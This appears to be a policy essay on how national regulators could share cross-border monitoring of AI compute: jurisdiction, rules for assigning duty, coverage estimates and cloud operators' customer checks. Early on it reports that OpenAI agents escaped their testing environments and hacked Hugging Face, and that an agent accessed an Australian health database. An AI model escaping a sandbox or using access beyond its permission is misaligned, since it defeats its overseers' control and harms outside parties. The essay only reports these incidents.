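# How national regulators could divide the monitoring of dangerous AI across borders

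## Why oversight of AI crosses borders, and what a state may lawfully do abroad

Artificial intelligence (AI) runs on specialised chips in data centres. The companies that own the chips, train the models and sell the services are often based in different states, and their customers can be anywhere with an internet connection. National regulators oversee these companies, but their powers mostly stop at the border. Part of their work is monitoring, which means gathering and checking information on how people develop and use AI, rather than punishing them for breaking the rules. Because AI can cause harm in one state while the evidence is in another, regulators depend on each other and on companies for information they cannot collect themselves.

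A hypothetical case shows the difficulty. A customer in state U rents chips in a data centre in state H. The data centre's operator has its headquarters in state O. The customer uses the chips to run an AI model trained by a developer in state D. With the model's help, the customer finds weaknesses in the computers of hospitals in state T, breaks in and locks staff out of patient records. H is the host state, O is the operator's home state and D is the developer's home state. If the operator sells its services in T, then T is also a market state.

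Recent events come close to this. In September 2026 Australia's prime minister disclosed that an agent (a program that carries out tasks by itself) from the American company OpenAI had accessed a government database of health statistics. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), a review of that month's UN meetings by New York University's Center on International Cooperation, reports the disclosure. It also describes how a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of their testing environments in July and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The July intrusion needed no malicious customer, which shortens the chain, but investigators still need the developer's records.

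### What regulators would need to see, and who holds it

A monitoring regime would have to detect large training runs, because they show who is about to have a powerful model. It would also have to detect large-scale dangerous use, such as the hospital attack, and receive reports of serious incidents quickly.

The operator sees a training run on rented chips as an unusually large block of computing power (compute) going to one client for weeks. Only the developer knows what it is training and how the model did in safety tests. Use of a model is harder to see. When a customer uses a model through the developer's online service, the questions and answers are left on the developer's computers. But the customer in the running case has a copy of the model on rented chips, so the developer in D sees nothing. Anyone can arrange this with an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters are free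 to download. The operator knows who pays, how many chips they use and for how long, but ordinarily not what the chips are computing. The hospitals in T are the first to know that something has happened, but they have little idea who did it.

So the operator is the only company with a continuing relationship to the attacker, though it does not know that its client is an attacker. Many proposals start with operators because of this relationship. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim et al., 2024) describes them as keepers of records and as verifiers of what AI companies say about their computing. GovAI's *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service* compares cloud companies with chip manufacturers, which are in a weaker position. A manufacturer controls where a chip first goes but has no direct say over who gets it next, while a cloud company can keep verifying its users and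 cut off those who fail. Lawyers call these customer checks "know your customer."

Records are useful only if someone checks them. Shenzhen University, which has links to the Chinese government, used advanced Nvidia chips remotely through Amazon's cloud while American rules restricted Chinese access to them. According to *Closing the Remote Access Loop* in *Issues in Science and Technology*, the case came to light only because Reuters journalists searched Chinese procurement documents. Amazon presumably already had an account, invoices and usage logs for this client.

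### Making rules that reach abroad

International lawyers divide a state's authority, or jurisdiction, into parts. *Extraterritoriality* (Kamminga, 2020), an entry in a standard encyclopedia of international law, distinguishes the authority to make rules, to decide disputes under them, and to make people comply. The five states face loose limits on making rules but strict limits on enforcing them. Most confusion about "extraterritorial" regulation comes from failing to distinguish the two.

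The distinction goes back to a 1927 judgment of the Permanent Court of International Justice. A French and a Turkish vessel had collided on the high seas, killing Turkish nationals, and France objected when Turkey put a French national on trial for it. The court found for Turkey on its president's casting vote. It held that a state may not use its power "in any form in the territory of another State" without a rule that permits it, but that states have wide discretion to apply their own laws, in their own courts, to events elsewhere. Kamminga thinks the court described this discretion too generously, since states in practice accept such laws only where there is a sufficient connection between the state and the event. American lawyers speak of a "genuine connection", which can be shown in several accepted ways.

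Territory is the least controversial basis for jurisdiction. State H may regulate the data centre because it is in H, whoever owns it, and State U may regulate what the customer does in U.

Under the long-established principle of nationality, a state may also regulate its own citizens and companies wherever they are. The Transnational Litigation Blog's *A Primer on Extraterritoriality* gives the example of the American ban on bribing foreign officials, which covers any business organised under US law or with its principal place of business in the United States. On this basis, O may require its operator to check customers at the data centre in H, and D may require its developer to keep records of foreign users.

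State T, the victim, has neither the building nor the companies, but it can invoke the effects doctrine, which lets a state regulate conduct abroad that has substantial consequences at home. The doctrine developed in American competition law, and the European Union has since used it against Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google. Kamminga warns that nobody agrees on its precise contents. The US Supreme Court's version, for competition cases, covers foreign conduct that was meant to produce a substantial effect in the country and did produce one. In the running case, that test plainly covers the customer, but it may not cover the operator, which rented out chips and intended no effect in T.

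T might also invoke the protective principle, which covers conduct by foreigners abroad against a state's security or other fundamental interests. The examples in H2O's *Restatement (4th) § 412 Jurisdiction Based on the Protective Principle*, an online casebook's copy of the American Law Institute's wording, include espionage, certain acts of terrorism and counterfeiting, but do not mention hospital computers. A 2006 study for the International Law Commission, the UN body that works to codify international law, suggested that the principle might suit new kinds of cybercrime, but Kamminga calls the conditions for using it ill-defined. Two other grounds add little here. A state may sometimes act because the victims were its nationals, which is widely accepted for terrorism. Any state may prosecute a few crimes such as genocide and torture, but AI misuse is not one of them.

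All five states therefore have some claim to make rules for part of the case, and customary law does not rank the claims. The Third Restatement, an earlier American restatement of the law, held that states must weigh their own interest in regulating against that of other states. Its successor dropped this requirement because state practice did not support it, as the Transnational Litigation Blog explains. Overlapping claims are normal, and the operator may have to give separate records to H, O and T. It may also not have to give records to any government, if each assumes that another is handling the matter.

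AI laws already apply abroad. The EU's AI Act covers foreign providers that intend their systems' output to be used in the Union (quoted in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, 2025). California applies its laws based on where the user is, regardless of where the company is (*Global AI Governance Overview*, 2025). One of them covers any AI system that is publicly accessible in the state and has over a million monthly users. Britain has been extending corporate criminal liability abroad for fraud, bribery, money laundering and other offences, and *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) predicts that it will do the same for crimes that AI agents commit or assist.

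States also limit the reach of their own laws. American courts presume that a federal statute applies only at home unless Congress has clearly indicated otherwise, so an American law on customer checks that did not mention data centres abroad might well not cover them. The EU's highest court upheld the application of the Union's emissions trading scheme to American airlines in 2011, but in 2019 it declined to make search engines apply the European "right to be forgotten" outside the Union.

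### Enforcing them there

A state's rules may apply to conduct abroad, but Kamminga finds the law on enforcing them there "quite straightforward": without the host state's consent, it is unlawful. Enforcement includes police investigations, serving court papers and compelling people to produce documents. Monitoring is not exempt. If T's regulator wants to enter the data centre in H and demand the customer file, it needs H's permission, even if it does not intend to fine anyone.

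Consent can take many forms. States usually obtain criminal evidence from abroad through a mutual legal assistance treaty, under which one state's authorities formally ask another's for help. The Congressional Research Service's *Extraterritorial Application of American Criminal Law* (2010) treats the host's active assistance as preferable to its mere acquiescence. Informal contacts between police forces are often enough. Under a 1998 agreement, the Netherlands even allowed Scottish judges to sit on its territory to try two Libyans for the Lockerbie aircraft bombing.

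States do sometimes break the rule. French agents sank the Greenpeace ship *Rainbow Warrior* in New Zealand in 1985, killing one person. France later apologised and agreed to compensation, which Kamminga reads as an admission that it had broken international law. States usually follow the rule, though, and a state that gets no cooperation from abroad cannot enforce even a valid law there. *Red Teaming AI Policy* mentions lawyers in Italy and South Korea who have no leverage to make websites hosted in the United States take down their citizens' content.

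A state can instead press the company at home, without sending officials abroad. In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, a study of data centres outside the United States, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026) note that several states, including the United States and China, have laws that oblige their own companies to hand over data wherever it is stored. But they add that a legal claim over a data centre is not the same as control of it. Whether the state gets the data depends on its power to enforce, the company's cooperation and existing agreements between the governments.

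The host state can also pass a blocking statute, a law that forbids companies to comply with another state's measures. Britain passed one in 1980 and the EU in 1996, both in reply to American laws. The EU passed its statute in the same year that the US Congress voted to penalise foreign firms for dealing in property that Cuba had expropriated. The US government eventually suspended enforcement of that law after strong protests. If H passed a blocking statute covering AI records, the operator would have to disobey one of the two governments.

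### When a state becomes a global enforcer

A global enforcer is a state that applies and enforces its own rules on other states' territory without their consent. No treaty or court offers a test for identifying one. The working test here, constructed from the rules above, has three questions: where does the state act, on whom, and who imposes the penalty?

| What the state does | Where it acts | On whom | Who imposes the penalty | Global enforcer? |
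|---|---|---|---|---|
| O orders its operator to check all customers, including those in H | At home | Its own company | O, at home | No |
| T makes customer checks a condition of selling cloud services in T | At home | A company that trades there | T, at home | No |
| T asks H to inspect the data centre, and H agrees | Nowhere abroad; H's officials do the work | A company on H's soil | H, under its own law | No |
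| T's officials enter the data centre, or break into its computers from T, without H's consent | In H | An operator and a customer outside T | T | Yes |
| O threatens any company in the world that serves the attacker | At home | Foreign companies with no tie to O | O, by shutting them out of its market | Disputed |

Where the state acts matters most. An uninvited search in H fails the test even if the target is the searching state's own company. The remote break-in belongs in the same row because the computer being searched is in H. The Lotus judges ruled out the use of power "in any form", which seems to include a remote search. Not every government would accept this, and T's officials would argue that they never left their offices.

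O's order to its operator differs from T's hacking on the second question, even though an employee in O can fetch a file from H with the same few keystrokes as a hacker. O is commanding a company that it already governs and that can contest the order in O's courts. H also keeps its authority over the building and could even enact a blocking statute, whereas T's hackers would leave H no say.

The test fails for the case in the bottom row. Officials stay at home and the penalty falls there, so on a strict reading nothing has happened on foreign soil. But the foreign companies' only link to O is their fear of losing its market, and the governments affected by the American measures on Cuba plainly did not regard those measures as a domestic matter. It seems right to treat such threats as global enforcement, even though they are carried out at home. A monitoring regime that depended on them would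 have a much weaker claim to rest on consent.

A state can also pass the test and still be overbearing if enough of the world's operators have their headquarters there. *Extraterritoriality's Empire* challenges the basis of the permissive view of lawmaking abroad. It ties the practice to the history of empire and argues that self-determination, a people's right to govern itself, should limit it. This is a minority position against what the article itself calls conventional wisdom, but host states with large foreign data centres and small regulators may find it persuasive.

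### Which AI problems need international handling

Cooperation between states takes time and money, and much of AI regulation can do without it. *What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?* (Dennis, Clare and colleagues, 2024), a study led from Oxford, is the fullest attempt to work out which parts need it. The study assesses nine policy areas in the governance of data, compute and models against four factors that give states a reason to cooperate.

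Oversight of AI crosses borders for four reasons. The first is cross-border externalities, meaning harm that one state's laxity does to another, as H's does to the patients in T. The second is regulatory arbitrage, where companies move to wherever the rules are weakest. *AI regulation* models this as a game in which a government regulates, companies either adapt or evade, and the government then tolerates the evasion or extends its rules across borders. The third is uneven capacity. H may have the legal right to inspect the data centre but no engineers to send. The fourth is interoperability, since an operator with customers in dozens of countries can run one system of checks far more easily than dozens of incompatible ones.

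Dennis and colleagues found strong benefits from handling five areas internationally: oversight of compute providers (their term for operators), incident monitoring, model evaluation, risk management protocols and content provenance (tracing where a text or image came from). They found lower or mixed benefits for data privacy, data provenance, bias mitigation and chip distribution.

The result for operators is unsurprising, because the running case scores high on all four factors. The result for chips is more interesting, because chip export controls are the tool that states have actually used. The study is a structured judgement about where cooperation would be beneficial. It does not measure any working scheme, and governments may refuse to cooperate even where the likely benefits are large. Heim and colleagues favour oversight through operators but see this danger. They expect competition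 between the United States and China for the lead in AI to give states strong incentives to misuse the access that such oversight provides. Customers who fear spying would then avoid operators from countries with that access, and support abroad for the scheme would shrink.

### How things stand in December 2026

The binding rules on AI are national or regional, like those of the EU and California. Governments also discuss AI extensively with one another. The G7 has its Hiroshima AI Process, the OECD has a programme of work on AI governance, and governments have held summits in Britain, South Korea, France and India. The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, open to every state, held its first session in Geneva in July 2026 and meets next in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) argues that including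 everyone gives the forum legitimacy but makes agreement on substance harder.

Governments are paying more attention to AI. In the UN General Assembly's debate of September 2026, 128 of 194 statements mentioned it, compared with five delegations four years earlier. On 23 September, the Security Council held its first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. The Center on International Cooperation reports that Michael Kratsios, a White House science adviser, said at the meeting that talks between governments must not slide into "global governance". The United States and China have nonetheless made a narrow deal on AI incidents.

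China has meanwhile founded its own institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries, including Russia, Brazil, Serbia and Cuba, signed the agreement to establish it, as Stan (2026) reported in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*. China says its purpose is to promote cooperation and global governance in AI, which does not amount to a duty to monitor AI. Talks on autonomous weapons, a narrower subject that states have discussed at the UN for thirteen years, ended in November without a mandate for binding rules, according to Mills (2026) in *UN Robot Arms Talks Collapse, No Binding Treaty Until 2028*.

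No binding international regime for monitoring AI appears to exist. The nearest thing to one is the argument in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) that states already have a more general duty to prevent harm. The paper starts from human rights law, which obliges states to protect life, and from the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, which has held that a state can be responsible for significant environmental damage abroad caused by activities on its territory or under its control. The paper extends this principle to any threat to life that originates in a state, including dangerous AI. If that is right, H already has a duty to the patients in T, and O and D may have one too, through the companies under their authority. But this general duty does not settle which of them should have been monitoring the customer.

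## Rules for assigning responsibility, and how much each would cover

A monitoring regime would need a rule for choosing the responsible regulator. The rule could depend on the location of the data centre, the operator's headquarters, the developer's headquarters, the market, or the chip supplier. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) lists most of the same candidates, but for deciding which state's law an AI system should itself obey.

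The rules give different answers because companies and their facilities are often in different countries. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) splits the AI supply chain into 137 elements and records, for each country, which ones its companies supply and which take place on its soil. Swiss companies supply nine elements, but only one takes place in Switzerland. Vietnamese companies supply one, while four take place in Vietnam.

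### Following the data centre or its operator

Under a location rule, H has the duty in the running case. Its inspectors can enter the building, count the machines and compare the electricity bill with what the operator has declared, all without anyone's permission. But they cannot see the rest of the customer's business. An attacker who rents a small number of chips in each of four countries looks like a small customer in each one, and the accounts that would connect the rentals may be at the operator's head office in O.

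A customer of a large public cloud can escape this rule in seconds by picking a region outside H from a menu. Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins explain in *Compute North vs. Compute South* (2024) that anyone who rents AI chips from such a cloud has to choose the region where the work will run. Services that run finished models can offer a similar choice. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes a setting that lets Anthropic's customers either keep processing in the United States or allow it globally.

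Operators are less mobile. They can build their next data centre in a country with laxer rules, but they care a great deal about how soon it opens. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimates that a one-year delay would cost an illustrative 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its life, or more than 5% of its total value. The Endowment also ranks quick access to power above energy prices and tax incentives. If that is right, a duty to keep customer records would drive few operators away, but a monitoring permit that took a year to obtain might drive away more.

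Under a headquarters rule, the duty moves to O. The operator has accounts for all its data centres, so O's regulator can ask it for records of everything the customer rents from it in any country. But O cannot inspect the building in H without consent, and customer accounts don't help when a company uses its own chips. Meta, for example, trained its early Llama models on private clusters, so there was no outside customer to check.

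It can also be hard to identify the operator. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, a set of estimates from a research organisation that tracks AI trends, notes that Microsoft gets some of its computing from smaller cloud companies and rents it out again. Outside investors partly own some data centres. An operator that wanted a gentler regulator could set up a separate company abroad to run its foreign sites, so regulators would have to decide whether the rule applies to each company or to the whole group.

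This confusion has already caused a gap in Europe. NIS2, the EU's main cybersecurity directive, lets a cloud company deal with a single national regulator. Some companies in Italy failed to register in 2025 because they thought this rule covered their whole corporate group. The Italian authority has since explained that the rule applies to each legal entity separately, according to *NIS2*, a briefing by the law firm Bird & Bird.

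The customer can rent from an operator with a different home state, and host governments may even encourage this. Tech Policy Press' *Which AI Sovereignty Are You Buying* describes European plans to shield sensitive work from American and Chinese laws that apply to a cloud provider wherever it stores the data.

### Following the developer

D's regulator can learn what a model can do, how it performed in safety tests, and who uses it through the developer's own service. In the running case, D has the duty to monitor but has nothing to monitor on the day of the attack, because the customer is running a copy of the model. D could have done more good earlier, when the developer tested the model and decided whether to release it.

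This rule covers the best-known companies but leaves out most of the chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading American developers were using at the end of 2025, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip. The central estimates are 1.7 million for OpenAI, 1.6 million for Google DeepMind, 1.2 million for Anthropic, 1.0 million for Meta's AI lab and 0.6 million for SpaceXAI, or about 6.1 million together. Epoch AI also estimates that Google as a whole has around 5 million, a quarter of the world's total, which implies that the total is about 20 million and that the five developers would be using about three-tenths of it. The estimates are uncertain (DeepMind's could be from 1.0 to 2.5 million), but Epoch AI also concludes that most AI compute probably does not go to frontier developers.

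Much of the remainder does not need to be monitored for danger, since it does things like choosing which advertisements people see. But it also includes rented chips on which customers run copies of models, as in the running case. Such a customer could avoid D by downloading an open-weight model from a developer in another state. A developer could in principle avoid D too by moving its headquarters, though it would have to take its staff and investors with it.

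### Following the market or the chips

States without big AI companies or data centres may still have customers those companies want. Lehdonvirta and colleagues contrast the United States, which has authority over developers, with the European Union, which has authority over an important market for them. A market regulator can demand records as a condition of sale, and it is close to the people who are harmed.

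This rule fits the running case poorly. The operator sold the rental to a customer in U, so U has the duty. T, where the hospitals were locked out, is a market state only if the operator also sells there. An attacker who knew this would rent from an operator with no business in T. A company can also escape the duty by leaving the market, which would be hard in the EU but easy in a small country. Because a large operator sells in dozens of countries, dozens of regulators could hold the same duty at once.

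The supplier rule brings in a sixth state, S, the home of the company that designed the chips. S is nearly always the United States. Epoch AI's *Estimating the costs of AI chip production* attributes over 60% of total compute to Nvidia's chips and much of the rest to Google's and Amazon's. S's regulator can find out who first bought the chips and how many they bought. In the running case, it would learn that a respectable operator had bought them legally, but the sales records would not show the rental to the attacker.

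Smugglers escape this rule on a large scale. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that they brought more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a central estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents through 2025 (range 290,000 to 1.6 million), roughly a third of China's total compute. Sales records are still valuable for finding undeclared data centres, because their owners had to get the chips from somewhere.

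### Who would get the work

*AI Compute Sovereignty*, by Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, measured three things that correspond to the location, operator and supplier rules: where AI compute is, which country's companies own the data centres, and which country's companies supply the chips. It counted the cloud regions (clusters of connected data centres) run by nine large providers with about 70% of the world market. Of the 225 regions, 132 had AI chips, and these were in 33 countries, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*. Twenty-four of the countries had chips suited to training models, and the other nine could only run finished ones. Brazil was the only host in South America, and South Africa was the only one in Africa. A location rule would therefore leave most of the world's regulators with no large AI cloud to monitor.

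The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded* gives counts for the same regions by the provider's nationality. Comparing the two counts shows how much work would move if responsibility were assigned by headquarters instead of location.

| | AI cloud regions on its territory | AI cloud regions run by its companies |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 26 | 87 |
| China | 22 | 39 |
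| European Union (for companies, Europe) | 27 | 6 |
| Rest of the world | 57 | 0 |

At least 61 of the 87 American-run regions must be outside the United States. American regulators would be responsible for a fifth of all regions in the census under the location rule and two-thirds under the headquarters rule. The last row shows zero only because the researchers chose three providers each from the United States, China and Europe. Smaller cloud providers exist elsewhere but are not in the census.

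A count of regions also doesn't measure their size. The first round of the census, from October 2023, counted 27 AI-equipped regions in China and 22 in the United States. But eight of the nine regions worldwide that offered the H100, then the most powerful chip for training, were in the United States, and the ninth was in the Netherlands. Cloud companies treat the number of chips in each region as highly confidential, and none of the ten experts whom Lehdonvirta and colleagues interviewed would or could give figures. The OECD's *AI compute* has since continued the census in finer geographical detail, but it also lacks these figures.

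Estimates of the chips themselves give different results. Using customs records and estimates of domestic production, Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that 72% of AI compute since 2022 had gone to the United States and about 10% to China. It also estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Chinese companies owned just over 5%, excluding smuggled chips and compute they rent abroad, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026).

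The location and headquarters rules give the United States about the same share when one counts chips instead of regions. American regulators would do most of the monitoring under either rule, and under the developer and supplier rules too. The choice among the four matters mainly for the remaining quarter or so, which includes some of the fastest-growing places. Synergy Research Group's *US Rises Again as Synergy Updates Its Ranking* (2026) names Johor in Malaysia and Jakarta in Indonesia among the high-growth locations for hyperscale data centres, the very large sites of major cloud and internet companies.

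### How much the United States could reach

Since the 72% and the 71% overlap, adding them would be wrong: a Google chip in Virginia is in both. The combined figure has to come from data on who operates the data centres outside the United States. Richardson, Yi and colleagues collected such data for the study mentioned earlier, *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*

The team searched for projects in 193 countries and found 775 in 123 of them. They asked Perplexity, an AI search tool, a standard question about each country, then recorded 26 variables by hand from the news articles, government announcements and industry reports behind its answers. When the tool found nothing clear, they searched manually. The projects include supercomputers and clouds as well as ordinary data centres, and some were only plans. They represent about $360 billion of investment. Collection ended in the third quarter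 of 2024, before much of the recent building boom.

| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment value |
|---|---|---|
| American company | 18% | 48% |
| Chinese company | 8% | 5% |
| Domestic company | 10% | 11% |
| Other foreign company | 12% | negligible |
| None identified | 53% | 36% |

The first two columns of numbers differ because the sites American companies run are more expensive on average. These companies operate 27% of the projects with a reported AI purpose, which account for 56% of the total value. They were the only identified operators in 26 countries, and Chinese companies were the only ones in eight. But Richardson and colleagues could not identify an operator for more than half the projects, perhaps because operators for some planned sites had not yet been announced. They also found more than $10 billion of projects in countries such as India, Taiwan, South Korea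 and South Africa with no identifiable American or Chinese operator.

The estimate of American reach starts from a finding that 54% of the world's capacity is on American soil, where the location rule applies. If American companies operate 48% of the 46% abroad, as they do by value in the dataset, the headquarters rule adds 0.46 × 0.48, or about 22 percentage points, for a total of 76%. Using the 56% figure for AI projects instead gives a total of 80%.

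The sum combines figures that are not comparable. The 54% comes from Synergy Research Group's *Hyperscale Data Center Count Hits 1,136* and covers electrical capacity, in megawatts, only at hyperscale sites operating at the end of 2024. Hyperscale sites had 44% of all data-centre capacity in early 2025, according to Synergy Research Group's *The World's Total Data Center Capacity is Shifting Rapidly to Hyperscale Operators*. Much of that hyperscale capacity is used to store files and run websites. The 48% is a share of dollars, from a sample that includes small sites and projects that may never open. About 12% of the projects had run into delays, cancellations or similar trouble. Multiplying the two figures assumes that a dollar buys the same amount of compute everywhere and that the sample resembles the foreign 46%.

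Some of the errors point in opposite directions. The calculation treats every unidentified operator as non-American. If American companies accounted for about 75% of that investment, as they do where the operator is known, the total would rise to 88%. But public information on Chinese data centres is scarce, so the dataset probably overstates the American share abroad. Replacing the 54% with Epoch AI's 72% for chips gives about 85%, though this still multiplies a share of chips by a share of dollars. US law could reach most of the world's AI compute, but the second digit of each of these percentages is unreliable.

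Legal reach over a company also does not mean that a regulator is monitoring it. The United States had legal reach over Amazon when Shenzhen University rented Amazon's chips, but journalists were the first to find the case. Other states may not even have the relevant rules. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found one jurisdiction with no governance of general-purpose AI. France, considered apart from EU law, had no instrument on reporting serious incidents.

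### From reach to coverage

To estimate coverage, one can divide the relevant AI activity into segments, such as work at large clouds, at small operators and in undeclared data centres. Each segment has a share *s* of the total, and a chance *p* that at least one regulator detects a violation there. Then:

coverage = *s*₁*p*₁ + *s*₂*p*₂ + … + *s*ₙ*p*ₙ

The shares add up to 1. A state with undisputed authority over a segment adds nothing to coverage if its regulator never monitors it, because *p* is then zero.

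Adding a second regulator raises *p* by an amount that depends on where that regulator gets its information. Suppose two regulators each detect 54% of violations, working from unrelated evidence. The chance that both miss a violation is 0.46 × 0.46, or 21%, so together they catch 79%.

Now suppose that both regulators read the same report from the operator. Some attackers fool the operator, so the report contains signs of only 60% of violations. Each regulator notices nine signs out of ten, so one alone again catches 0.6 × 0.9, or 54%. With two, the chance that both overlook a sign falls to 1%, so they catch 0.6 × 0.99, or 59%. The second regulator adds five percentage points instead of 25. More regulators could never raise the figure above 60%, because the report contains no signs of the other violations.

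The table applies this to the whole formula, using invented numbers. Reports from small operators contain signs of only 30% of violations, and undeclared data centres send no reports. In the last column, the second regulator ignores the reports and relies on inspections and sales records, which reveal 30% of violations in every segment.

| Segment | Share | One regulator, operator's reports | Two regulators, same reports | Second regulator with its own evidence |
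|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large clouds | 60% | 54% | 59% | 68% |
| Small operators | 25% | 27% | 30% | 49% |
| Undeclared data centres | 15% | 0% | 0% | 30% |
| **Coverage** | | **39%** | **43%** | **57%** |

For the large clouds, inspections and sales records are much weaker evidence than the reports. They still add 18 points of coverage, while a second reading of the reports adds four. Part of the 18-point gain comes from undeclared data centres, which rereading the reports would not find. The real gain would probably be smaller, because an attacker careful enough to deceive the operator is likely to be careful about other traces too.

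*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests gathering evidence that does not depend on the operator's word, from inspections, documents from suppliers of specialised data-centre equipment, security cameras, and satellite or infrared images. It also borrows a practice from the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check the design of nuclear facilities. Data-centre inspectors could similarly check a building's design for hidden rooms.

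Trade statistics are another source, and it helps to have both countries' records. Juniewicz found in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25 but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, and either figure alone would have looked like ordinary trade.

### Gaps, duplicated work and misplaced trust

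Duplicated work gets noticed, because an operator that has to send the same customer file to H, O and T in three formats will complain. The complaint has some merit, since each regulator spends staff time on a file that another has already read, when that time could go to inspections that nobody is doing. Gaps in monitoring produce no complaints, because the companies that are missed, like the Italian ones that failed to register, have no reason to tell anyone.

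Regulators can also share a duty on paper while each relies on the other in practice. In the example above, one regulator that noticed 90% of the signs caught 54% of violations. If a second regulator joins and both relax so much that each notices only half the signs, together they notice 75% and catch 0.6 × 0.75, or 45%, of violations. With these numbers, two regulators catch fewer violations than the single regulator did whenever each notices fewer than about 68% of the signs.

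No one has measured this effect for AI regulators, and it may be smaller for them, but it is a good reason not to give two regulators the same task. If O is responsible for the accounts and H for the building, neither can assume that the other has covered its task, and the two use different evidence.

### First, second and fallback responsibility

The five rules therefore work better together than as alternatives. The division proposed below is based on the strengths and gaps of each, and no group of states has adopted it.

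| What needs watching | First responsibility | Second responsibility | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers on rented chips | Operator's home state, from customer accounts | Host state, from inspections and power use | Market states, through conditions on sale |
| Training runs, and use through the developer's own service | Developer's home state, from test results and usage logs | Operator's home state, from rental records | Market states, through conditions on sale |
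| Undeclared data centres | Host state, from inspections | Chip supplier's home state, from sales records | None that may enter; other states can only press the host |

In the running case, O would have primary responsibility for the customer and H would have secondary responsibility. If both failed, U could act because the operator sold the rental there, and T could act if the operator does business there. D would be responsible for the model's testing and release, and S would be responsible for telling H about missing chips.

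Host states have grounds to object to the first row, which puts a foreign regulator, usually an American one, ahead of them on their own territory. Putting H first would respect its authority there and keep inspectors near the machines, but it would split the customer's file among as many as 33 countries, some of which have few AI engineers. Amazon, Microsoft and Google alone have 57% of the world's hyperscale capacity, according to Synergy Research Group, so a regulator with access to those three companies' accounts could follow a customer from country to country. That seems a good enough reason to put O first, provided H can inspect on its own initiative.

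The EU already mixes rules in this way for cybersecurity. Under NIS2, telecommunications companies answer to each member state where they provide services, which is a market rule. Cloud and data-centre companies answer to the state of their main establishment in the Union. Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V*, a law firm's copy of the relevant articles, defines the main establishment as the place where the company mostly takes its decisions on cybersecurity risk. If that is unclear, it is where the company carries out its cybersecurity operations or, failing that, where it has the most employees. A company outside the Union that sells there must appoint a representative in a member state, whose regulator then becomes responsible. If it appoints nobody, any member state where it provides services may take legal action against it.

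These provisions leave little room for two regulators to wait for each other to act. The last one depends on whether a company has a representative, which anyone can check. A fallback for AI would be harder to write because U or T would have to know that O had stopped reading the operator's accounts. From outside, that would look the same as O reading them and finding nothing.

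## How a state can watch foreign use through its own companies

State O can give orders to the operator's head office, though it has no right to send inspectors into the data centre in H. It can require the operator to identify its customers, measure their compute use, report some of them and cut some off. Richardson and colleagues call operators "jurisdictional hooks" for this reason. The United States has the most reach through operators, since its companies run about 48% by value of the foreign projects in Richardson and colleagues' dataset. State D can give similar orders to its developer.

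### The operator's procedure, from sign-up to cut-off

*Governing Through the Cloud* gives operators four roles. As securers, they protect models and data from theft. As record keepers, they store information about who rented what. As verifiers, they check customers' identities and compare customers' stated activities with data from the machines. As enforcers, they limit or end a customer's access. Governments already give other companies similar jobs. Airlines verify passengers' identities, and banks keep records and stop illicit payments. Reporting to a government is a separate duty, since an operator could keep records for years and disclose them only under a warrant.

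The securer's role affects monitoring because a thief who copies a model can run it where nobody is watching. Heim and colleagues think good commercial security stops most opportunistic attackers but almost certainly does not stop state-backed hackers.

The procedure starts when a customer opens an account. The operator already collects names, bank details and internet addresses, but customers can falsify much of this. Identifying the beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns or controls the customer, is harder. For risky clients, banks carry out enhanced due diligence, which can include commissioning an intelligence report on the owners. An operator could do the same for its largest customers.

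Under American law, whether a company needs a licence for advanced chips already depends partly on who owns it. CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes guidance from May under which the requirement covers subsidiaries of companies headquartered in China and other countries under an American arms embargo, wherever the subsidiaries operate. Checking only where a company is registered would therefore miss a Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing company.

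Next, the operator records how much the customer computes. Without looking at the work itself, it can calculate an upper limit from its own bills:

compute = number of chips × peak speed × time × share of peak speed achieved

It then compares the result with a threshold. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 set one at 10²⁶ operations for training a single model. An H100 chip has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ operations per second. If the chips achieve 34% of that, a customer would need about 38,000 of them for 90 days to reach the threshold. (*Governing Through the Cloud* gives around 60,000 on the same assumptions, which seems too high.)

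The attacker in the running case would fall far below the threshold: a hundred H100s running for a month at the same 34% perform about 9 × 10²² operations, roughly a thousandth of it. Heim and colleagues deliberately limit their scheme to the few customers who could build or run the most advanced models. This keeps it cheap and protects everyone else's privacy, but it would miss the hospital attacker. It seems better to require a basic identity check for anyone who rents AI chips, and to save the ownership investigation and compute reports for customers above a threshold.

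If a customer crosses the threshold, the operator reports the customer to O's regulator. The report could contain only the customer's name and owners, the number of chips and the dates. Heim and colleagues also suggest a narrower version, in which the operator reports only when it has reasonable grounds to suspect a violation.

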